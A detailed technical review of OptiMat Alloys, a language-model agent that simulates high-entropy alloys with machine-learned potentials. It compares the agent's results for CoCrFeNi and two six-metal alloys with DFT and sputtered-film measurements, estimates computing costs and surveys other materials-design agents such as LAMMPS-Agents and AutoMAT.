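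The agent searches the database before it calculates, so it may keep returning a result from an old potential after the user has installed a better one. Averages can also mix results from different versions of a potential. If ten entries for an alloy come from one version and five from another, their standard deviation combines the effect of the arrangement with the effect of the update. The two effects can be separated if the search uses the stored version.

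Which alloys have stored results depends on what people have asked. An alloy may be missing because it is a poor candidate or because nobody thought of it. A machine-learning model trained on the entries would have the same bias. Nearly three-quarters of the current structures are FCC, so the model would learn much less about BCC alloys, which include many of the refractory metals for high-temperature use.

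### What a later user can repair

Because the entries contain detailed results as well as summary values, a later user can correct some errors without running a new simulation:

| Problem or new need | What the stored data allow | New computing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference energy for a pure metal | Recalculate the formation energy from the raw energy and composition | None for the alloy |
| Better rule for ductility | Apply it to the stored elastic constants | None |
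| Properties under pressure | Add pressure times volume to the stored free energies and find the new minimum | None, within the stored range of volumes |
| Outdated or faulty potential | Relax the stored atoms again with another potential | Minutes for the structure, longer for stiffness and thermal properties |
| Poorly mixed arrangement | Detect it from the stored positions, then build a new block | The whole calculation |

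A defect like the one in MACE-MPA's reference energy for iron could distort the formation energy of every iron alloy, but correcting it would take only one subtraction per entry. If a block turns out to be poorly mixed, a user can also follow the links between entries to find every recalculation that started from it.

Provenance doesn't show whether a result is wrong, though. Someone first has to find the error by comparing the entry with DFT, an experiment or another potential.

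### What has to stay fixed to reproduce a result

According to Hu and Turlo, a researcher must keep the potential, the random choices and the language model the same to reproduce an agent's result.

The researcher needs the exact version of the potential, because developers release new versions under similar names. Ideally, the researcher also has the same version of the simulation software. Keeping a copy of the Docker container is a practical way to preserve both.

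The most important random choice is the arrangement of the atoms. A researcher who starts only from the composition will get a different arrangement and a slightly different result. For the formation energy of CoCrFeNi in 500-atom blocks, two such results should typically differ by no more than about 1.4 meV per atom. To reproduce the original value more closely, the researcher can start from the stored arrangement.

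The language model affects the choice of steps and the explanation more than the numbers. Keeping a local copy of the model protects against changes by an online provider. The researcher should also record the model's temperature, a setting unrelated to heat that controls the randomness of its wording.

The database fields Hu and Turlo list don't include the language model or the conversation. They also note that no standard format yet records the whole chain from potential to language model. A researcher who publishes a result from the agent should therefore save the conversation and the language model's name along with the entry's identifier.

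## Results for a known four-metal alloy and two six-metal alloys

Hu and Turlo tested the whole procedure on three alloys. One is CoCrFeNi in equal parts, which metallurgists know well and which has DFT results and measurements for comparison. The other two are six-metal alloys from a thin-film experiment, for which almost no calculations existed.

### CoCrFeNi against DFT and experiment

For CoCrFeNi, Hu and Turlo generated fifteen random arrangements at each block size and simulated them with MACE, NequIP and the conservative version of ORB. The table gives averages for 500-atom blocks, except in the last three rows, which are for 48-atom blocks at 300 kelvin. The lattice parameter is the edge length of the repeating cube.

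| Property | MACE | NequIP | ORB | DFT, atom by atom | DFT, averaged medium | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice parameter (Å) | 3.531 | 3.547 | 3.539 | 3.544 | – | – |
| Formation energy (meV per atom) | 85 | 68 | 70 | 78 | – | – |
| *C*<sub>11</sub> (GPa) | 234 | 239 | 188 | 228 | 259 | – |
| *C*<sub>12</sub> (GPa) | 143 | 155 | 121 | 143 | 183 | – |
| *C*<sub>44</sub> (GPa) | 135 | 132 | 113 | 109 | 146 | – |
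| Bulk modulus (GPa) | 173 | 183 | 144 | 172 | 209 | – |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 225 | 218 | 179 | 195 | 225 | 172 and 208 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 8.37 | 8.28 | 8.37 | – | – | 8.20 |
| Thermal expansion (10⁻⁶ per kelvin) | 15.2 | 12.8 | 14.9 | – | – | 14.5 |
| Heat capacity (J per gram per kelvin) | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.422 | – | – | 0.45 |

All three potentials agree with DFT on the lattice parameter to within 0.4% and on the formation energy to within 10 meV per atom. Stiffness is harder to predict. The most comparable DFT values come from simulating blocks of individual atoms, as OptiMat Alloys does. The other DFT values come from the averaged-medium method that the Darmstadt group used for its grid. The two DFT methods differ by 37 gigapascals in the bulk modulus, almost as much as the three potentials do, so the measured error depends on which DFT values are used. Compared with the atom-by-atom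 values, the bulk modulus from MACE is almost exact, while NequIP's is 6% too high and ORB's is 16% too low.

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal ORB's error. A user who ran fifteen arrangements with ORB would report 144 ± 1 gigapascals, which is 28 gigapascals below the DFT value. ORB is also the default, so a user who doesn't change the settings gets the least accurate bulk modulus of the three.

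ORB does best for shear, though. Hu and Turlo write that it underestimates all the elastic constants, but its *C*<sub>44</sub> is slightly above the atom-by-atom DFT value, while MACE's is 24% too high. These errors also affect Young's modulus, which is 15% too high with MACE, 12% too high with NequIP and 8% too low with ORB. Switching to MACE is good advice for calculating the bulk modulus of an alloy like this one, but the table doesn't support it for Young's modulus.

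The measured Young's moduli can't settle the question. Both come from nanoindentation, in which a tiny diamond tip presses into the surface and stiffness is calculated from how the material springs back. The lower value is for milled powder and the higher one for a sputtered film. Hu and Turlo expect such samples to be less stiff than a perfect crystal at absolute zero because of heat, pores, fine grains and strain. That is reasonable, but it means a low measured value is consistent with almost any higher prediction.

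The film value is from Nagy, Rohbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Combinatorial Study of Phase Composition, Microstructure and Mechanical Behavior*. They measured moduli between 182 and 241 gigapascals at 19 places on one wafer, where the proportions of the four metals differed widely, and saw no systematic pattern. With that much variation, a single reading of 208 can't distinguish MACE from NequIP, and it is weak evidence even against ORB. *Structure Zone Investigation of Multiple Principle Element Alloy Thin Films*, a study of sputtered CoCrFeNi, identifies one source of scatter. Repeated readings varied considerably on some films, mostly because the tip had touched irregular growths on the surface.

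The direction of the grains also affects the measured stiffness. In most of the FCC part of the film, the grains had grown with a cube diagonal, the stiffest direction of the crystal, pointing out of the surface. The tip also pushes material sideways, so it would measure less than the 322 gigapascals that MACE's elastic constants give along that diagonal. But a dense film with this texture should still be stiffer than the 225 gigapascals for randomly oriented grains. If MACE is right, pores and other defects therefore have to account for more than the 17 gigapascals in the table.

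MACE and ORB predict thermal expansion to within 5% of the measured value, while NequIP's prediction is 12% too low. The predicted heat capacities agree to within half a percent, but all are about 6% below the measurement. They agree because, at room temperature, atomic vibrations in almost any metal of this kind contribute close to the classical limit of three times the gas constant per mole of atoms, or 0.443 joules per gram per kelvin for CoCrFeNi. The measured value is above that limit. Most of the gap between prediction and measurement probably comes from conduction electrons and magnetism, which the calculation leaves out, so a better potential would hardly reduce it.

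All three densities are also 1 to 2% too high. If the measured sample had no pores, its density corresponds to a lattice parameter of 3.573 ångströms, while the potentials give 3.55 to 3.56 at the same temperature. DFT gives 3.544 at absolute zero, which would still be too small after normal thermal expansion. So part of the error probably comes from PBE, the DFT approximation behind all the potentials.

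### When disorder outweighs the formation energy

In an ideal random mixture of four metals in equal parts, disorder lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 4 per atom, so it cancels CoCrFeNi's positive DFT formation energy at

*T* = *E*<sub>f</sub> / (*k* ln 4) = 77.9 meV / (0.0862 meV/K × 1.386) ≈ 650 K

NequIP's formation energy would give a temperature of about 570 kelvin, and MACE's about 710. Hu and Turlo describe the alloy as metastable, which fits this picture below that temperature, and as stabilised by entropy, which fits it above.

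The estimate leaves out vibrations, magnetic disorder and short-range order. If vibrations added just 0.1*k* per atom to the alloy's entropy relative to the pure metals, the temperature would fall to about 610 kelvin. Short-range order has opposing effects on the temperature, because it lowers both the alloy's energy and its entropy.

A larger problem is that the 650 kelvin figure compares CoCrFeNi with four separate metals, which are not its most stable alternative. If only chromium separated out, the remaining mixture of cobalt, iron and nickel would keep 59% of the mixing entropy. If that mixture had a formation energy of zero, CoCrFeNi would need about 1,600 kelvin to become more stable than the mixture and separate chromium. The assumption is crude, and vibrations and magnetism could change the result a lot, but it shows that 650 kelvin can't serve as a guide to heat treatment.

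### A wafer with hundreds of six-metal alloys

For the harder test, Hu and Turlo used a film described by Wang, Pethö and colleagues (2025) in *High-entropy alloy mapping in the Co-Cr-Fe-Mo-Ni-W compositional library*. The film suited the test because it contains many compositions of the same six metals in one sample. Wang's team deposited it, 3 micrometres thick, on a silicon crystal by magnetron sputtering, in which charged argon atoms knock metal atoms off a target and onto the surface opposite. Each metal had its own source, and each spot received most from the closest sources, so the share of each metal ranged from about 5 to 40% across the film.

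Wang and colleagues then mapped the structure with synchrotron X-rays and the mechanical properties with nanoindentation. Most compositions were amorphous, meaning their atoms had no regular pattern. BCC crystals a few to tens of nanometres across formed near the tungsten and molybdenum sources, and HCP crystals formed near cobalt and nickel. The HCP crystals contained very many stacking faults, places where a layer of atoms sits in the wrong position relative to the layers below. The film also had pores, which made it softer.

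An amorphous result is not unusual for this technique, since atoms that land on a cool surface have little time to arrange into a crystal. In *Exploration of high-entropy alloys and metallic glasses*, Wang, Pethö and colleagues (2026) report that about 80% of the compositions in a later film of six refractory metals were amorphous, which they attribute to the large differences in atomic size. OptiMat Alloys always builds a crystal, so for a composition picked at random from either wafer, it would most likely return properties for a structure that the film doesn't have.

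Hu and Turlo avoided this by choosing one composition from each crystalline region. The BCC alloy is the tungsten-rich one from earlier sections, which includes 34.9% tungsten, 20.7% molybdenum and 19.3% chromium. The HCP alloy has 38% cobalt, 21.3% nickel, 15% iron, 10.2% chromium, 8.4% molybdenum and 7.1% tungsten. They simulated fifteen arrangements of 54 atoms for each alloy, using only MACE. In the HCP crystal, *a* is the distance between neighbouring atoms within a layer and *c* is the height of two layers.

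| Property | BCC alloy, MACE | BCC film | HCP alloy, MACE | HCP film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* at absolute zero (Å) | 3.036 | – | 2.543 | – |
| *a* at room temperature (Å) | 3.054 | 3.08–3.11 | 2.554 | 2.510–2.522 |
| *c* at room temperature (Å) | – | – | 4.171 | 4.128–4.139 |
| Bulk modulus at absolute zero (GPa) | 258 | – | 192 | – |
| Bulk modulus at 300 K (GPa) | 247 | – | 186 | – |
| Young's modulus (GPa) | 236 | 199 | 215 | 152–168 |

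The film's lattice parameters are ranges for the whole BCC or HCP region, not values for the two modelled compositions. The stiffness comparison is similarly inexact. Hu and Turlo quote a stiffness of 199 gigapascals alongside the film's highest hardness, 7.8 gigapascals. Wang and colleagues measured that hardness on an alloy with 25.6% chromium and 16.4% molybdenum, about six percentage points more chromium and four percentage points less molybdenum than in the simulation.

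Wang and colleagues found that the lattice parameter followed the average size of the atoms. The simulated BCC alloy has more of the large molybdenum atoms and fewer of the small chromium ones than the hardest alloy, so its lattice parameter in the film should be about 0.01 ångströms larger. It therefore probably lies somewhat above the range's lower limit of 3.08, which would make the true gap wider than the one in the table.

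### Can strain explain the lattice parameters?

The BCC film's spacings are 0.9 to 1.8% larger than MACE predicts. The HCP film's spacings are smaller than predicted, by 1.3 to 1.7% in *a* and 0.8 to 1.0% in *c*. Hu and Turlo attribute both differences to stress left over from deposition, which they say stretches the BCC film and compresses the HCP film.

But a film on a wafer is free to move at its upper surface. If the wafer pulls it wider, it gets thinner, just as a rubber sheet does. The change in spacing therefore depends on which atomic planes the X-rays measure. For a film with equal stress σ in both directions along the surface, and equal stiffness in all directions, the relative change in spacing is

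ε = (σ/*E*) [(1 + ν) sin²ψ − 2ν]

where *E* is Young's modulus, ν is Poisson's ratio and ψ is the angle between the measured planes and the surface. For planes parallel to the surface, ψ is zero and tension makes the spacing smaller. For upright planes it makes the spacing larger. With the MACE values for these alloys, the effect changes sign at about 45 degrees.

Wang and colleagues probably measured mainly planes close to parallel with the surface. This inference rests on three earlier film studies by largely the same team, all done at the DESY research centre in Hamburg with the beam striking the film at only 3.84 degrees. Nagy, Rohbeck and colleagues (2021) explain in *Microstructure, Hardness, and Elastic Modulus* that they chose this angle to obtain a reflection from planes that lay parallel to the surface in most grains. Nagy and colleagues used the same angle in their 2022 study of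 the four-metal film, as did Nagy, Wątroba and colleagues (2024) for a film with copper and zinc in *Mapping the microstructure and the mechanical performance*.

If the six-metal film was no exception, both of Hu and Turlo's explanations have the stress backwards. The larger BCC spacings would indicate compression along the surface, and the smaller HCP spacings would indicate tension. This is physically plausible, because argon bounces off heavy targets such as tungsten with a lot of energy and can compress the growing film when it hits, while porous films are more often under tension.

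The measurement also explains how both HCP axes can appear to shrink. Stress along the surface can't shorten a single grain much in every direction, because the grain lengthens in one direction as it shortens in another. But the X-ray measurement combines reflections from many grains, and Nagy and colleagues found grains in more than one orientation in the HCP part of the 2021 film. Under tension, the planes parallel to the surface in each grain move closer together, so a lattice fitted to all these reflections has a smaller *a* and *c*.

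Strain still seems unable to explain the full size of the gaps. As a rule of thumb, a metal starts to deform permanently at about a third of its hardness, or 2.6 gigapascals for the BCC film. With MACE's stiffness, the BCC film would need a compression of about 2.9 gigapascals to explain the smallest gap and 6.2 to explain the largest. If the X-rays had instead measured upright planes, as Hu and Turlo's explanation requires, the film would need a tension of 3.1 to 6.6 gigapascals. The HCP film is softer than the BCC film but would need more than 4 gigapascals to account for *a*. With the lower measured moduli, the BCC film would need a compression of 2.4 to 5.2 gigapascals, so strain could account for the smallest gap but only about half of the largest. The HCP film would still need about 3 gigapascals or more.

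The 2021 team recorded whole diffraction rings and summed the intensity around them, so their data included some steeply tilted planes. That would weaken the effect, because shrinking and growing spacings partly cancel. If all directions counted equally, explaining the smallest BCC gap would require a tension of about 10 gigapascals, which is more than the film's hardness.

Bending offers a direct test. A film under stress curves the wafer beneath it, and Stoney's equation converts the curvature κ into stress:

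σ = *E*<sub>s</sub> *t*<sub>s</sub>² κ / [6(1 − ν<sub>s</sub>) *t*<sub>f</sub>]

Here *t*<sub>f</sub> is the thickness of the film, and the symbols marked s describe the wafer. *Nanocrystalline equiatomic CoCrFeNi alloy thin films* (2021) used this method on small coated squares, after subtracting the average curvature of uncoated ones. A uniform stress of 3 gigapascals in a film of 3 micrometres would bend a silicon wafer 10 centimetres across and half a millimetre thick by about 1.5 millimetres at the centre, which is easy to notice. Several members of the film team work at Empa in Thun, like Hu and Turlo, so this question would be easy to settle.

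### Could the potential be wrong instead?

Model error can explain part of the gap between the simulated and measured lattice parameters, but its effect differs between the two alloys. The potentials' average error in the alloy tests against DFT was at most 0.011 ångströms, while the gap is at least 0.026 ångströms for the BCC alloy and 0.032 ångströms for *a* in the HCP alloy. For CoCrFeNi, MACE's room-temperature lattice parameter is about 0.7% smaller than the measured density implies. Correcting for the same bias would close most of the smallest gap in the BCC alloy, but would widen the gap in the HCP alloy, where MACE's lattice is already larger than the film's.

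A rough check is possible without any simulation, by averaging the volumes of the pure metals in the right proportions:

| Volume per atom (cubic ångströms) | BCC alloy | HCP alloy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the pure metals | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| MACE at room temperature | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Film, whole region | 14.6–15.0 | 11.3–11.4 |

Real alloys do depart from this average, but MACE is within about 2.5% of it in both cases, while the film differs by 5 to 8%. The main cause of the mismatch is therefore more likely to be something unusual about the films, or how the spacings were derived, than an error in MACE. Trapped gas could push atoms apart, and Nagy and colleagues found 2 to 3% argon in their 2021 film. But that film came from a different sputtering machine with a particularly energetic beam, and argon wouldn't explain why the HCP lattice is too small. Pores, which Hu and Turlo mention as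 another contribution, don't by themselves change the distance between atoms.

The thermal expansion in the MACE prediction looks doubtful. The calculated lattice of the BCC alloy grows by 0.58% between absolute zero and room temperature, while pure tungsten and molybdenum expand by only about 0.1% over that range, and iron and nickel by about 0.2%. Even allowing for zero-point vibrations, the alloy's expansion seems several times too large. The fit over a wide range of volumes may be the cause. A more typical expansion would give a predicted lattice parameter of about 3.04 ångströms, which is even further from the film's value.

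### The stiffness gap

The Young's modulus calculated with MACE is 19% above the measured value for the BCC alloy and 28 to 41% above it for the HCP alloy. Hu and Turlo attribute the difference for the BCC alloy to the film's pores, which take up 4 to 8% of its cross-section, and to softening with temperature.

For round pores, stiffness falls by roughly twice the pore fraction, so these pores would lower it by 8 to 16%. Heating to 300 kelvin lowers the calculated bulk modulus by about 4% in the BCC alloy and 3% in the HCP alloy. If Young's modulus falls by the same percentages, the predictions become 190 to 208 gigapascals for the BCC film and 175 to 192 for the HCP film. The BCC range includes the measured 199, so the explanation is consistent with that measurement, but the HCP range is still above the measured 152 to 168.

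The shape of the pores may matter more than this estimate allows. In the 2024 film with copper and zinc, Nagy and colleagues found pores between upright columns of crystal on the wafer. They measured moduli of only 63 to 119 gigapascals and attributed these low values to the porosity. Such pores can keep neighbouring columns from supporting each other under the tip. If the HCP region of the six-metal film had more of them than the BCC region, that could explain the difference.

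Model error is a competing explanation. For CoCrFeNi, MACE's Young's modulus is 15% above the comparable DFT value. If MACE overestimates by the same percentage here, the corrected values at absolute zero would be about 205 gigapascals for the BCC alloy and 186 for the HCP alloy. That would nearly close the BCC gap without any pores. For the HCP alloy, combining this correction with the pores and the softening gives about 152 to 166 gigapascals, close to the measurements. For the BCC alloy, the same combination gives 164 to 180, which is too low. The bias in one alloy need not carry over to another, especially one with so much tungsten and molybdenum, because universal potentials sometimes make large errors on these metals.

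So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the film's defects, which was its purpose. To isolate that effect, someone would first have to calculate the stiffness of a few of the same 54-atom blocks with DFT. Repeating the calculation with NequIP would take less computation and at least show how much the result depends on MACE. But both potentials overestimate *C*<sub>44</sub> in CoCrFeNi, so agreement between them wouldn't be good evidence that the result is correct.

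The calculated ranking of the two alloys by stiffness is more reliable than either calculated value. MACE predicts that the BCC alloy is stiffer than the HCP alloy, as in the film, and Hu and Turlo attribute this to the BCC alloy's larger share of tungsten and molybdenum. But the predicted difference is only 10%, while the measured difference is 18 to 31%.

### BCC, FCC or HCP?

For each composition, Hu and Turlo also compared the observed crystal type with FCC. In the tungsten-rich alloy, BCC has the lower free energy at every temperature from 0 to 600 kelvin, in agreement with the film. This result is probably reliable, because tungsten, molybdenum and chromium make up three-quarters of the alloy, and each, when pure, has an energy 0.4 to 0.5 electronvolts per atom higher in FCC than in BCC. An error of tens of meV would not reverse the result.

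For the cobalt-rich alloy, however, the calculation puts FCC lower in energy than HCP by about 3 kilojoules per mole, or 31 meV per atom, although the film is HCP. Hu and Turlo suggest that FCC is the stable form in bulk metal and that stress, short-range order or the trapping of atoms during deposition produced HCP in the film.

Trapping is a sensible suggestion. Nagy and colleagues compared their four-metal film with equilibrium phase diagrams and concluded that most of it was far from equilibrium. In one cobalt- and chromium-rich spot of the 2021 film, they found HCP and FCC grains side by side with no measurable difference in composition. Whether a grain is HCP or FCC therefore seems to depend on how the film grew as well as on its chemistry.

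The 31 meV gap doesn't establish that FCC is the stable form, because it is close to the errors found in independent tests. Hart and Pursley found an average error of 33 meV per atom for MACE on ordered compounds. The agent's own alloy test gave a lower error of 14 meV, but that is still nearly half the gap.

However, much of the error should cancel, because FCC and HCP have the same number of nearest neighbours at the same distance and differ only in how the layers are stacked. An error in how the potential models the bond between cobalt and tungsten will appear in both crystals. Averaging fifteen arrangements also removes most of the random scatter. An error of 14 or 33 meV in the formation energy might therefore shrink to a few meV in the energy difference between the two structures. Fixing the ratio of *c* to *a* also has little effect. The film's ratio is between 1.637 and 1.649, close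 to the 1.633 in the simulation, and by the elastic estimate given earlier, the mismatch changes the energy by less than half a meV per atom.

If the errors do cancel, though, the size of the gap becomes suspicious. A stacking fault in an FCC crystal is in effect a thin slice of HCP, so its energy per area is roughly twice the HCP–FCC difference per atom, divided by the area of one atom in the layer:

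γ ≈ 2 × 31 meV / 5.65 Å² ≈ 176 millijoules per square metre

That is higher than the usual values for pure nickel, around 125, and far above the few tens that researchers usually find for alloys like CoCrFeNi. Cobalt, which makes up more than a third of this alloy, prefers HCP at room temperature. One would expect a much smaller gap, perhaps 5 or 10 meV, with either sign.

Rounding to whole atoms could explain the reported energy gap between the HCP and FCC blocks. The HCP block has 54 atoms: 21 cobalt, 11 nickel, 8 iron, 5 chromium, 5 molybdenum and 4 tungsten. The FCC block has 48, and the closest match is 18 cobalt, 10 nickel, 7 iron, 5 chromium, 4 molybdenum and 4 tungsten, so tungsten makes up a larger share of it. Based on how strongly the pure metals bind their atoms, this difference in composition alone would lower the FCC block's energy by about 16 meV per atom. The raw energies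 from DFT, which the potentials imitate, are measured from a different zero for each element. With typical values from the program VASP, the shift is nearly 40 meV per atom, more than the whole reported gap.

Hu and Turlo mention no correction for this, but checking it would take little work. A block of 108 atoms can be either FCC or HCP, so both structures could have exactly the same composition. The stored results may also be enough for a correction, since each entry includes its composition and raw energy. Until someone does this, the FCC result for the cobalt-rich alloy is better treated as undecided.

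Rounding doesn't threaten the BCC result. In that pair of blocks it also favours FCC, and BCC came out lower anyway.

### How long 200 alloys would take

Hu and Turlo report how long it takes to simulate one six-metal composition with MACE on their workstation card. Generating and relaxing fifteen blocks of 54 atoms takes about 2 minutes, calculating their stiffness takes another 80, and calculating their thermal properties takes 120, for a total of about 3.4 hours. They conclude that a single card could handle hundreds of compositions within days.

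For the full set of properties, this is too optimistic:

| Calculation for each composition | Minutes | Time for 200 compositions |
|---|---|---|
| Structures only | 2 | 7 hours |
| Structures and stiffness | 82 | 11 days |
| Structures, stiffness and thermal properties | 202 | 28 days |
| The same, plus the free energy of a second crystal type | about 324 | 45 days |

All these figures assume that the card runs continuously. It can complete about 50 compositions in a week. The claim holds easily if the user wants only lattice parameters, densities and formation energies, which are often enough to rule out the least promising alloys.

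Simulating three atomic arrangements per composition instead of fifteen would also cut the time for the full set of calculations on 200 alloys to just under six days. The Young's modulus of a single 54-atom arrangement of the BCC alloy typically differs from the average by 5 gigapascals, so an average of three would be uncertain by about 3 gigapascals. This is much smaller than the 46-gigapascal difference between the MACE and ORB potentials for CoCrFeNi. The time saved would be better spent on rerunning the most interesting alloys with a second potential.

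## Other alloy-design agents and the step from simulation to a real alloy

OptiMat Alloys is one of many programs in which a language model operates scientific software. Hu and Turlo surveyed 20 others from materials science and chemistry, released since 2023. Thirteen can simulate atoms or molecules, and the other seven predict properties with machine learning, search stored knowledge or carry out laboratory experiments. According to the survey, OptiMat Alloys is easier to install than most of these agents, keeps its results for reuse, and gives users a way to estimate uncertainty.

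### Installation, storage and error bars

Hu and Turlo rate installation on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Score | What the user has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open a website | Aitomia, AutoSolvateWeb, AGAPI-Agents |
| 2 | Start a ready-made program or container | OptiMat Alloys, LangSim |
| 3–4 | Install one package and configure a little | – |
| 5–6 | Install several packages or set up a complex environment | – |
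| 7–8 | Compile software, set up a database or get access to a supercomputer | AtomAgents, LAMMPS-Agents (both 8) |
| 9–10 | Obtain special hardware or proprietary software | None |

The 20 agents average 4.8, and no agent that runs on the user's own machine scores lower than OptiMat Alloys and LangSim. The websites are even easier but are less useful for studying alloys, because Aitomia and AutoSolvateWeb handle molecules and AGAPI-Agents limits structures to 50 atoms.

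Hu and Turlo wrote the scale and report no trial in which other people installed the programs. Some of the scores are debatable. Special hardware is grounds for a 9 or 10, but OptiMat Alloys gets a 2 even though its published computing times depend on an Nvidia card. LAMMPS-Agents gets an 8 on the assumption that the user compiles LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, from source code. But LAMMPS also comes in ready-made versions, and Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, who developed the agents at Argonne National Laboratory, describe the supercomputer as optional.

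Starting a container is still easier than compiling software, so the ranking is probably right at the extremes. A better test would be to time a dozen experimentalists from the download to their first correct result. This would also show whether they requested the right alloy and understood the answer, which matters more than saving an hour on installation.

According to the survey, none of the 20 agents writes its results to a lasting, shared database. Neither does OptiMat Alloys yet, because its database is still local. In November, the Empa announcement on AZoM still presented storage "for traceability, reuse, and future benchmarking" as a difference from comparable tools. Hu and Turlo write that most of the surveyed agents produce traceable results, so the real difference is reuse.

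The survey also found that the agents that simulate atoms use one potential and one arrangement of atoms, so the user gets a number without an error bar. OptiMat's ability to show this uncertainty may be its most useful advantage. Its three potentials differ by about 40 gigapascals on the bulk modulus of CoCrFeNi, a difference that an agent with a single potential would not show. But OptiMat users see it only if they ask for a second calculation with another potential.

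### Who chooses the potential, the workflow and the alloy

Installation scores say little about how the agents work. A more informative comparison is which decisions each system leaves to the language model.

LAMMPS-Agents, by Vriza and colleagues, divides the work among eleven agents. One searches GitHub or the web for a suitable interatomic potential, and others specialise in melting points, elastic constants and vibrations. A reviewer agent corrects the LAMMPS input file when a run stops with an error, so it would not catch an unsuitable potential if the run finished normally. The need to find an existing potential also limits the range of alloys, because hardly any traditional potentials exist for mixtures of four or five metals. The melting-point tests covered iron, gold, titanium, silicon and two alloys of two metals, gold–copper and nickel–copper.

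The system can, however, calculate melting points, which OptiMat Alloys can't. The method needs a block that is half solid and half liquid, and a language model that can process images checks from a picture whether the block is ready. Vriza and colleagues tested three such models on six pictures. For one picture, GPT-4o reported slightly too much liquid and recommended an adjustment, o3 accepted the block, and Qwen3-VL-8B reported a perfect crystal with no liquid. Ordinary code could check this by counting the atoms with crystalline surroundings, as OptiMat Alloys does after every relaxation. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes an agent system for the same kind of simulation, which is meant, like Empa's, to make the method easier to use and more widely adopted.

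*El Agente Gráfico* (2026), a system for quantum chemistry, takes nearly the opposite approach. It represents workflows as typed graphs, which are flow charts in which every step specifies the kind of data it takes and returns. The software can therefore reject a step that receives a list of energies instead of the molecule it needs. Human developers wrote the first graphs. For comparison, the team let a coding agent based on GPT-5 write quantum-chemistry procedures freely. The agent produced procedures, but they lacked required scientific checks, and it used more tokens than the graphs did. The evidence is anecdotal because the comparison was made during development, with only one run for each of two tasks.

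The team then gave newer coding agents written instructions for building such graphs, including tests, explicit failure handling and a record of provenance. The agents used these instructions to write workflows that collect and check data on porous crystals. A coding agent could extend OptiMat Alloys in a similar way. If a user needed a surface energy, the agent could draft the missing tool, and a specialist would check it once instead of checking every later run.

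Peivaste and Belouettar let the language model itself choose the alloy. The user names a target crystal structure, such as FCC, and the agent has up to 25 steps to find at least five compositions that are likely to have it. Fixed code checks that each proposal has at least four elements and that none exceeds 50%. A classifier then estimates the probability of four outcomes: FCC, BCC, both together, or BCC with intermetallic compounds (ordered compounds of metals, which are often brittle). They built the classifier from 4,753 experimental records, holding back a tenth for testing, and it assigned 95% of the test alloys to the right class.

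These records describe alloys that people have made, so the classifier reflects the structures of alloys produced in a furnace, whereas OptiMat calculates free energies only up to 600 kelvin. But Peivaste and Belouettar removed alloys whose reported structure differed between manufacturing routes, so the classifier can't predict the effect of processing. It also doesn't predict stiffness or strength, only structure.

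In the agent's evaluation, a proposal counted as a "rediscovery" if 13 averaged properties were close to those of a real alloy in the test set. The agent's best proposals were rediscoveries 38% of the time for FCC, 18% for BCC and 38% for the mixture of both. Random search and a standard optimisation method produced almost none, although both found compositions that the classifier rated more than 99% likely to be FCC. The classifier evidently gives equally high probabilities to compositions far from any alloy in its data, where its accuracy is unknown.

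The comparison favoured the agent because its instructions included typical compositions for each structure and a hint about where to start, while the other methods received only a list of suitable elements. Closeness to known alloys is also an odd measure of discovery. A version of the agent without the metallurgical guidance rediscovered more known alloys because it kept proposing alloys from well-known families. When the target was a mixture of BCC and FCC, only 39% of its proposals were distinct, compared with 100% for the guided agent.

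One rule in the instructions predicts an alloy's crystal structure from its mean number of valence electrons per atom, which is about 8.7 for known FCC alloys and 7.3 for BCC ones. For the two six-metal alloys that Hu and Turlo compared with a film, the mean is 6.8 for the tungsten-rich alloy and 8.3 for the cobalt-rich one. These values point to BCC and FCC respectively, the same structures that MACE predicted after hours of computing. (The cobalt-rich film is HCP, which the classifier doesn't include.) So the free-energy calculation is most useful when such averages don't clearly indicate a structure.

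### Why OptiMat Alloys does not search

OptiMat Alloys has no tool that proposes the next alloy, though adding one looks feasible. Dai and colleagues' guided search for magnetic alloys needed about 160 compositions. With MACE, relaxing one 54-atom block and calculating its stiffness takes about five and a half minutes, so 160 alloys would take about 15 hours.

More seriously, a search for the best alloys tends to select ones whose properties the model overestimates. Suppose 160 alloys all had the same true stiffness, and the potential's errors were independent with a typical size of 20 gigapascals. The top-ranked alloy would then appear about 50 gigapascals stiffer than it is. Similar alloys share some of their errors, so the effect is smaller among them than among very different alloys. A person who asks about one alloy chosen for other reasons mostly avoids this problem. An automatic search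 would need to repeat its best results with a second potential, and preferably with DFT, before anyone tested those alloys in the laboratory.

### AutoMAT: from a written target to a tensile test

A composition that nobody has calculated before is new data, but most metallurgists would not call it a new alloy until someone has made it and measured something useful. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMAT, a system developed mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. AutoMAT turns a written target into a few candidate alloys, which people then cast and test.

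In the first case, the target was a density below 4.36 grams per cubic centimetre and a yield strength of about 850 megapascals. Yield strength is the stress at which a metal begins to deform permanently. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended titanium alloys, extracted data from a handbook and selected Ti-185, a commercial alloy with 1% aluminium, 8% vanadium and 5% iron by weight, as the starting point. This stage took minutes and cost less than a dollar.

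Next, a program called Thermo-Calc used stored thermodynamic data to calculate which phases form as a composition solidifies. A formula then estimated the yield strength from the strength of the main phase, the hardening effect of the dissolved metals, and the grain boundaries, with every grain assumed to be 100 micrometres across. AutoMAT compared many compositions close to the current one, moved to the best, and repeated this for five rounds. It ranked them by

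*f* = yield strength / e<sup>density</sup>

with the strength in megapascals and the density in grams per cubic centimetre.

Finally, the team melted the pure metals in an electric arc, cast them in a copper mould and pulled at least three samples of each alloy until they broke. It repeated the whole process for a high-entropy alloy of aluminium, cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel, this time with yield strength as the only target. Elongation is how far a sample stretches before it breaks:

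| Alloy (% of atoms) | Predicted yield strength (MPa) | Measured yield strength (MPa) | Elongation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-185, the starting alloy | 770 | 831 | 7.0 |
| 82.8 Ti, 13.0 Al, 4.0 V, 0.2 Fe | 771 | 865 | 4.3 |
| 81.4 Ti, 16.8 Al, 1.6 V, 0.2 Fe | 772 | 943 | 3.6 |
| 11.2 Al and 22.2 each of Co, Cr, Fe, Ni, the starting alloy | 532 | 305 | 56.2 |
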